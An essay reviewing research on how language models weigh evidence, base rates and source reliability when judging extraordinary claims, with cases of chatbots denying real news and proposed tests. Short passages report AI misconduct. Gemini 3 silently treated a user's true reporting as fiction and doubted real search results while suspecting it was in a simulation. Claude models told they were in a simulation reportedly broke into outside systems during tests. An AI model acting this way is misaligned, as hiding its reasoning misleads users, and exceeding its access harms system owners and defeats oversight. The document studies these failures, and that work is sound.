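In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, ten models kept answering almost every question. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, but at penalties of 10 or more, its choice of whether to answer matched that confidence only 26% of the time. Instructing it to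 use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using the confidence the models had stated. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where a model that never answers scores 0. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, because their stated confidence was far too high.

Moon's own experiment shows that models can decline many questions without following a threshold. It tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short factual questions. With a target of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that wording, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

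One possible explanation is that the models lacked a good estimate of how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by giving them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

A larger model does use its confidence to decide whether to answer, but it applies its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, given no threshold, declined questions as if it required about 77% confidence. A penalty of about 3.3 points per error would justify that threshold. Instructions did not easily change GPT-4o's behavior. In an experiment that Moon summarizes, it declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident.

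Applying the threshold outside the model is safer, but it also needs care. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the models' confidence into probabilities, then used a simple rule to decide whether to answer. When those questions came from the same mix as the test, the rule clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a target of 50%. When the conversion was set on one collection of trivia and applied to another, the rule did worse than the instruction at a target of 75%. A conversion set on ordinary trivia could fail even more badly on extraordinary claims.

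### What developers tell models to do

Developers' published instructions contain no numerical thresholds. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but a threshold depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, and the model has to estimate that itself.

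Anthropic gave a more definite rule for events after the knowledge cutoff in May 2025, when it published the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. In it, Anthropic told Claude that it could not know about such events and should neither confirm nor deny claims about them. A chatbot that followed this rule would not have denied Maduro's capture.

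A model should not doubt a claim about an event after its training cutoff just because it has not heard of the event, but the base rate still applies. If a user says that the Golden Gate Bridge moved to Egypt last month, the model has good reason to doubt it even though it could not have heard the news. The model also has to be able to tell that the event came after its cutoff, which is difficult when the claim has no date.

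### When a model reads something that contradicts it

Looking a claim up helps only if the model gives the right weight to what it finds. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early test of this, asked six models of the time 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. Each model answered once from memory and once with a document that contained the answer. The researchers changed the answer in the document to values ranging from a tenth of the true figure to ten times it.

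When a model's first answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the first answer was wrong, both switched about 90% of the time. The models accepted a figure less often the further it was from the truth. In one example, a drug's true maximum daily dose was 30 milligrams, and GPT-4o had answered 20 from memory. It accepted a document that said 45 but kept its answer of 20 when the document said 300.

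The models applied this rough version of the base-rate check without instruction. It stopped many absurd figures but let more of the believable errors through. A model with this habit may also resist a surprising figure that is true. The figures from Wu and colleagues are out of date for current models, but experiments from 2026 show that models still have trouble weighing sources.

### Trusting a dog

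Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) directly compared small models with the odds rule in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", where X was an option the researchers had chosen whether or not it was right. They sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint to measure how much the hint changed the model's odds of choosing X. On average, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds by about 11 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 8 for Gemma 4 E2B. A professor's opinion multiplied them by about 47 and 31, respectively.

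In another experiment, the hint came from a predictor with a stated accuracy *r*, which chose at random among the three wrong options whenever it erred. As with the last digit of a town's population, the errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio is *r* divided by (1 − *r*)/3, or

3r / (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy the predictor does no better than chance, so the ratio is 1 and the hint should change nothing. Below 25%, the hint should count against the option. The table converts the average shifts that Guo and colleagues measured into multiples of the odds.

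| Stated accuracy | Correct multiple | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 297 | 74 | 7.0 |

Gemma responded almost identically to a predictor that was nearly always wrong and one that was nearly always right. Qwen distinguished between them somewhat better. It came close to the correct multiple for a source with 95% accuracy, but gave far too much weight to every source at or below 75%. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds by about 1.6 in both models. Both could move the other way when a hint was explicit, becoming less likely to choose X if a professor thought the answer was *not* X.

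Both models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the error may not be the same in frontier models. Guo and colleagues chose small models because the experiment needed up to 500 answers per question and condition.

### Weighing websites

Larger models also had trouble with real sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984, then told it that a certain news site gave a different figure and asked what it thought now. The site's figure was either correct or off by a factor of two or three in either direction. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable experts considered them.

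How far the models changed their answers was barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or its popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but no better at telling good sources from bad. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%.

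Part of this indifference may be reasonable, because a site that prints political falsehoods can still copy a school statistic correctly. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the claim, but that would not explain why popularity mattered more than reliability.

Asking the models to rate each site before answering helped, and it also showed that they made errors both in judging the sources and in acting on those judgments. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' ratings, so the ratings contained some information about the sources. The size of the models' changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings.

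Another prompt instructed the models to combine their earlier answer and the new evidence optimally, in proportion to the source's reliability. With this prompt, the models took more account of reliability, but they also changed their answers too much and abandoned correct ones more often. So a model instructed to reason like a Bayesian may still fail to do so.

### Hearsay and the amount of evidence

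Language models usually give less weight to information when it is second-hand. In an example from *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, until we learn that there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang gave 15 model configurations similar situations and introduced the new fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The first wording moved their probabilities by 16 to 29 percentage points in the expected direction. In 13 of the 15 configurations, the shift was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller with "Someone said that".

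For GPT-6.1 Sol, the reduction was 5.4 points out of 25.3. Its probabilities also moved in the wrong direction slightly more often, in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2%, so it did more than discount the report. The data includes only the direction in which each fact should move a belief, so Jhang doesn't conclude whether the discount was too large or too small.

A model also has to keep track of how much evidence supports what it already believes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine open models (8 to 397 billion parameters) the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as totals of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses' weight it gave the old evidence. The correct weight is 64 tosses in both formats, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

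The models treated the full list of 64 tosses as if it were between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model and the exact question, and treated the total as if it were between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Suppose 48 of the first 64 tosses were heads, or 75%, and then only 4 of the next 16. Pooling all 80 tosses gives 65% heads. A model's estimate will fall to 43% if it treats the first 64 tosses as 9, but only to 70% if it treats them as 151.

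The errors almost disappeared when models wrote the numbers down. Three of the open models reasoned before answering. They listed the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the sum. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a list or a total. Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the total only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

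A system that searches the web and condenses what it finds may record only that "three sources confirm the strike." That note leaves out whether the sources were independent and how reliable they were, so a model that reads it later can't weigh them correctly.

### Who should do the arithmetic

These results favor using an outside procedure to combine the evidence and apply the threshold. The best current models can probably multiply a prior by a likelihood ratio if they write both down, as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did in the simpler task of counting tosses. But a few lines of code can do the same multiplication without error and with almost no compute, and applying the threshold is the step that models have most consistently failed to do.

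*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure of this kind for forecasting and research questions. For each piece of evidence, the system gives a model only the question and that piece, and the model describes how strongly that piece supports each possible answer. The system then converts these descriptions into likelihoods and combines them with a prior using a fixed formula. If several pieces come from the same source, the system keeps only one.

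The ordinary method, in which the model reads all the evidence at once and gives a forecast, had an average gap of 18.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On the same evidence, LEAP's gap was 8.8 points. Giving the ordinary method the same prior reduced its gap only to 15.1 points, so most of the improvement came from how LEAP handled the evidence. But without a prior, LEAP's gap was 21.3 points, worse than the ordinary method's. Without the step that removes repeated sources, LEAP's gap was 15.8 points. The full procedure used about twice as many tokens as the ordinary method. A version that rated each piece of evidence only once used about as many tokens as the ordinary method and had a gap of 12.2 points.

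LEAP would need changes before it could be used to judge extraordinary claims. When it has no reliable base rate for a question with fixed options, it uses what Chen and colleagues call an unbiased and conservative prior. If this means treating the options as equally likely, LEAP would start by giving the claim that the Golden Gate Bridge is in Egypt a 50% chance of being true. For numerical questions with good historical data, LEAP also discards any evidence more than four standard deviations from the historical average, assuming it is probably a mistake such as a wrong unit. That assumption is often right, but the rule would also discard an accurate report of a record-breaking event. A better rule would be to check such evidence.

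An outside formula also depends on its inputs. If a model supplies the likelihood ratio for a website, that ratio may reflect the same insensitivity to sources that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. The procedure should use independent ratings or error counts where they exist. The model would still find the claims, read the sources and judge what each one reports about the event, because code cannot easily do this.

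Suppose the system searches for the meteorite after all and finds a parish website that describes the strike. If such a page would turn up 30% of the time when the strike was real and 0.1% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 300. The probability then rises from 5% to 94%, above the 89% needed to state the strike plainly. A model that multiplied the odds by about 5 whatever the source, as Gemma did, would reach only 21% and leave out an event that was very probably real. But if the parish had copied the story from an AI-written history of the church, the ratio would be close to 1, and the probability should stay at about 5%.

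## How the check rejects true events, and how to test for it

In "Of Miracles", part of Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, an Indian prince refuses to believe that water turns solid in cold weather. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly" because nothing in his experience resembled frost. A model that weighs claims against base rates can make the same mistake, and chatbots have already denied real news for similar reasons.

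Hume pointed out that the prince had seen water only in a warm climate, so he could not be sure how it behaved in a Russian winter. Ice was extraordinary to him but did not contradict anything he had observed. In base-rate terms, he had used the wrong reference class.

Suppose the prince puts the chance that water ever turns solid at one in a million, and a traveller's report has a likelihood ratio of 20. The report raises the probability to only about 1 in 50,000. Now suppose he allows a 5% chance that water freezes in places colder than any he has known. The same report raises that probability to about 51%, and a second, independent report with the same ratio raises it to about 95%. A model needs a similar allowance for changes in the world since its knowledge cutoff.

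### Chatbots that denied the news

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, an editor at Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

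Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, blames their design, because a model on its own has no information about events after its training. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR argues that the cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked it the same question two days later. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers blame the software that decides when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power.

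ChatGPT had no memory of the capture because the event came after its training cutoff, and it found no reports because it didn't search. It denied the event, instead of saying that it couldn't tell, because it also made the mistake of treating its lack of information as evidence that the capture hadn't happened.

The case did not meet two of Goldberg's five conditions for the would-have-heard check. Not enough time had passed for the news to enter the model's training data, which ended 15 months too early. News sites had reported the capture, but those reports would not reach a model that did not search.

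The United States had seized a foreign ruler before, when Manuel Noriega of Panama surrendered to US troops in January 1990. Suppose the chance that it captured Maduro after the model's training cutoff was 1 in 1,000, and that people are 500 times more likely to ask why it happened if it did happen. The question alone raises the probability to about one in three, which is high enough to justify a search. If the model also counts the lack of any record in its training data as evidence, as though the data would include such an event 99.9% of the time, the probability drops to about 1 in 2,000, and a flat denial looks reasonable.

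The problem was intermittent. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired's test and guessed that OpenAI had already patched it. Republic World (2026) put the same questions to four chatbots, and most answered accurately. But *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), published as late as April, recounts one user's long dispute with ChatGPT about Maduro.

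Some suspicion was justified, because Google's AI tools had made some of the widely shared photographs of Maduro under guard at an airfield, as a watermark detector showed, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. But a forged photograph of an event is poor evidence that the event did not happen, because people also forge photographs of real events.

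### Evidence dismissed as fake

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reprints his account. Gemini accused him of trying to trick it, so he showed it news articles, images and Google search results. It replied that he had made them with AI, and claimed to find "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini looked up the news and accepted that he was right.

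The training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, so again not enough time had passed for the news to reach the model. Another of Goldberg's conditions, that no report has arrived, failed because Karpathy had supplied several.

The date was not an extraordinary claim. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people use them for a year or more, so in almost every conversation the true date is later than anything in the model's training data. Gemini seems to have relied instead on the base rate in text written before 2025, where nearly everything set in late 2025 is a forecast or a story. That base rate reveals almost nothing about the current date.

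In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes a less visible case of the same fault. When she asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue of her AI newsletter, the model treated her reporting as "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5 as an invented model in its reasoning. It mentioned none of this when it returned the edits, so she would not have known that it had rejected true claims if she had not read the reasoning.

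Other users saw Gemini doubt real search results. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* cites one who said this happened while he was using it to write code. In February 2026, a user who read Gemini's reasoning found that it was still treating current news as simulated or satirical, although it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. In these cases the search tool returned the reports, so the model could not have been drawing a conclusion from their absence. It gave the reports very little weight.

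A model's suspicion that it is in a test limits how far any evidence can raise the odds of an event, much as the possibility of a hoax that fooled every witness does. Suppose the model thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation that would show it these reports whether or not they were true. Then no number of reports can multiply the odds of the event by more than 10. Blair says that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. If such an environment would show it the same reports either way, they would be almost worthless as evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

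Gemini 3 Pro was also unusually prone to stating falsehoods. At release, it answered 53% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, more than any earlier model. But it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions, while some rivals declined to answer about half of theirs or more. A model that is overconfident in its memory will both invent facts and reject news it has not seen. Correcting that overconfidence could reduce both errors, whereas making the model more suspicious of everything would make it invent fewer facts but reject more true news.

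### Real videos that looked fake

These cases are anecdotes about a few products. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides error counts for a system with two checkers, both GPT-4o with different instructions. One examined a video's images and text for contradictions, tampering and manipulative language, and the other searched the web. A small model trained on labeled videos then combined their verdicts.

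One Chinese video reported that a man fell at a construction site and a steel rod pierced him from the armpit to the back of the head. The accident was real. The first checker called it "highly improbable" and concluded that the video was fake, although it had been told not to reject a video for implausibility alone. The second found no credible news reports and took that as a sign that the video was fabricated.

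Goldberg's condition of reliable coverage failed here, because news that a search can easily find does not include every accident on a building site. Luo and colleagues add that English reporting may have been sparse, that local outlets may have used other words for the accident, and that a date limit on the search may have excluded relevant pages. The checker still stopped searching before trying other queries.

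In an English example, the first checker rejected a real video of President Biden partly because it was dated 29 February 2024, which the checker treated as a nonexistent date even though 2024 was a leap year.

Luo and colleagues describe only these two errors, but their results show how common false flags were. The table gives the share of videos that each checker labeled fake.

| Checker | Real Chinese videos | Fake Chinese videos | Real English videos | Fake English videos |
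|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video content | 6% | 50% | 36% | 55% |
| Web search | 40% | 71% | 51% | 86% |
| Combined system | 23% | 92% | 11% | 82% |

The search checker rejected more real videos than the content checker in both collections. Missing coverage probably caused many of these errors, although the counts don't include the causes. The content checker was much better at separating real from fake on Chinese videos, while the search checker was much better on English ones. This would make sense if the searches found less of the relevant Chinese news.

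The combined system did better than either checker, but its final stage had learned the quirks of each collection, so it might do worse on videos from elsewhere. GPT-4o is also an old model. Most of the real videos presumably showed nothing extraordinary, so the rate of false flags on videos of real extraordinary events could be higher than the rate in the table.

### Chatbots that resisted propaganda

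A test from August 2026 had more favorable results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or allied groups had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral, such as whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with internet access.

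On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time.

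NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard on a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that NPR had counted some useful answers as failures and that such questions are rare in normal use.

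A bigger limitation here is that every story in the test was false. A chatbot that answered "that did not happen" to everything would probably have scored close to 100%. In its reply about Maduro, Perplexity first rejected the premise, then assessed the reporting and reached a firm conclusion. If US forces had not captured him, that reply would have counted as a successful debunk under NPR's method.

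A test should also count refusals separately, as an earlier NewsGuard audit shows. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. The remaining answers, presumably debunks, rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots became both more misleading and more helpful because they stopped declining questions.

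Four other benchmarks do not measure how often a model denies true extraordinary events. BullshitBench contains only nonsense questions, so a model can do well by rejecting everything. AA-Omniscience does not separate rare events from ordinary facts. LLMLagBench covers events before and after the knowledge cutoff, but all of them happened. Luo and colleagues included real and fake videos but did not sort them by how improbable the events were.

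### A test with matched claims

A developer could measure that rate with pairs of equally implausible events, one real and one imaginary, such as London Bridge's real move and an imaginary move of Tower Bridge. The pairs should cover famous and obscure events from before and after the knowledge cutoff. These examples are for a model whose training data ends in mid-2025.

| Kind of event | True claim | Matched false claim |
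|---|---|---|
| Famous, before the cutoff | London Bridge stands in Arizona | Tower Bridge stands in Nevada |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | A freak accident reported in one local newspaper | The same accident in a similar town |
| Famous, after the cutoff | US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 | US forces captured Colombia's president in January 2026 |
| Obscure, after the cutoff | A freak accident in a recent court record | The same accident at another company |

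Each extraordinary pair also needs an ordinary pair as a control, such as the true claim that a bridge carries a road and the false claim that it carries a railway. If a model flags ordinary true claims as often as extraordinary true ones, it is reacting to something other than rarity, perhaps unfamiliar names.

The true events should come from accident registers, court files and local archives. Lists of amazing facts are a poor source, because a model has probably seen those facts many times, each time with an assurance that they are true. The false versions need checking as well, since an invented accident may have happened. Developers' stated cutoff dates can be wrong, so it is safer to leave out events within several months of them.

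Without a search tool, the model should treat the true and false claims differently only in the first row. It knows famous bridges well, so it should accept London Bridge's move and reject Tower Bridge's. In the other rows it usually can't tell the two claims apart, so it should give both a similar, low probability and say that it can't confirm them, without denying either. Denying both captures would wrongly treat the model's failure to recall them as evidence that they didn't happen, while accepting both would ignore the base rate.

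With a search tool, the model should be able to separate the pairs in every row where a report is online. Comparing the two results would show whether a failure came from the model's reasoning or from a search that never ran. Each question should also be asked several times on different days, because in the Maduro case the same chatbot gave a wrong answer and then a correct one within hours.

The wording of the questions also matters, and NPR's pairs of neutral and leading questions are a good pattern for testing claims that users make. To test the check on a model's own claims, the developer would also have to insert each claim into a draft the model is writing and record what the check does with it.

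Tests should also vary the language of the question. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president, and DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of the population had. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about a similar petition in English, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. The comparison does not prove that language caused the difference, because the chatbots were different, but the effect of language is worth testing. A base-rate check should catch this claim in any language, since a third of Taiwan's population is about eight million people, an extraordinary number of signatures for one petition.

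By the 3/n rule, a developer who wants to show that the model denies fewer than 1% of true events of one kind needs to test about 300 of them and find no denials. A test with 300 claims for each of the eight cells in the table, and an equal number of ordinary controls, would contain 4,800 claims. Repeated answers about the same claim would not count towards the 300.

### Better judgement or more disbelief

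Suppose a check flags 60 of 100 false extraordinary claims and 20 of 100 true ones. After the developer adds an instruction to be more skeptical, it flags 80 of the false claims and 40 of the true ones. The check now catches more false claims, but it may be no better at telling them from true ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, has a standard measure of this. It assumes that the suspicion a check assigns to true claims and to false claims follows two bell curves of equal width, and computes the distance between their centers:

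d′ = z(share of false claims flagged) − z(share of true claims flagged)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the original check, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. For the more skeptical one, it is 0.84 − (−0.25), which is the same. The instruction only lowered the level of suspicion at which the check raises a flag. If the check had instead flagged 80 false wonders while still flagging only 20 true ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.7.

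Guo, Ye and colleagues tested models and people for this difference in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). They analyzed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and listed the persuasion strategies the claims used, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority. They then gave the list to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to play various Americans and rate how believable 280 new claims were, from 1 to 7. All 280 concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Forty were true, and GPT-4o had invented the other 240.

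Their main measure was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. Some versions of the briefing included a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not prove a claim false. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored it only on claims it reported having no factual knowledge of.

| Model and briefing | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no briefing | 4.03 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
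| GPT-4o-mini, strategies and reminder | 4.69 | 2.63 | 2.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no briefing | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strategies only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 |

With the full briefing, GPT-4o-mini believed true claims more and false ones less. Gemini, given only the list of strategies, came to doubt the true claims but believed the false ones as much as before. A test with only true claims would have caught this, while one with only false claims, like NPR's, would have shown no change. Adding the reminder widened Gemini's gap to 1.96.

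The gap can also grow because a model uses more of the scale, so Guo, Ye and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen true claim got a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. For GPT-4o-mini, this rose from 68% without a briefing to 81% with the full one. The strategies alone had already raised it to 82%, with a gap of only 1.61. Adding the reminder therefore widened the gap without improving GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the claims. A wider gap can still help a check with a fixed threshold, because fewer true claims fall below it.

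The effect on people was much smaller. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing did not significantly widen the average gap, though it helped somewhat with claims on unfamiliar topics. Their belief in true claims barely changed.

These results suggest a similar reminder for extraordinary claims, that rarity alone does not prove a claim false. The video checker had much the same instruction and still rejected the construction accident, so a developer would have to test whether the reminder works. In the experiment, an AI wrote every false claim to sound persuasive, so a list of persuasion strategies may not help much against a plainly worded claim about a meteorite.

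### What share of flags is correct

A test with equal numbers of true and false claims makes flags look more accurate than they will be in use. Let *b* be the share of checked claims that are false, *h* the share of false claims that the check flags, and *a* the share of true claims that it flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = bh / (bh + (1 − b)a).

The table assumes that the check catches 90% of false claims.

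| Share of checked claims that are false | 1% of true claims flagged | 10% of true claims flagged | 40% of true claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 69% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In Luo and colleagues' Chinese collection, 56% of the videos were fake, and about 70% of the search checker's flags were correct. If only 1% of the videos had been fake, fewer than 2% of its flags would have been correct. At the same 1% rate, the share of correct flags from the combined system on English videos would fall from 79% to 7%.

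A far larger share of the check's flags will be correct if it examines only extraordinary claims. Suppose a model writes a million claims, of which 1,000 are extraordinary and 100 of those are false. If the check examines every claim, catches 90 of the false extraordinary ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false flags, and under 1% of its flags will be correct. If it examines only the extraordinary claims and still catches those 90, it can wrongly flag 10% of the 900 true ones and half of its flags will still be correct.

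The share of flags that are correct falls as models improve. If 1% of a new model's extraordinary claims are false instead of 10%, that share drops from 50% to 8%, even though the check hasn't changed. To bring it back to 50%, the developer would have to cut the proportion of true extraordinary claims that get flagged from 10% to 0.9%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 330 true extraordinary claims with no false flags.

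At 8% precision, the check raises about 12 flags for each false extraordinary claim it catches. That is acceptable if a flag only starts a two-second search that the reader never notices. But if a flag makes the model tell a user "that didn't happen", about 11 of every 12 denials will be wrong.
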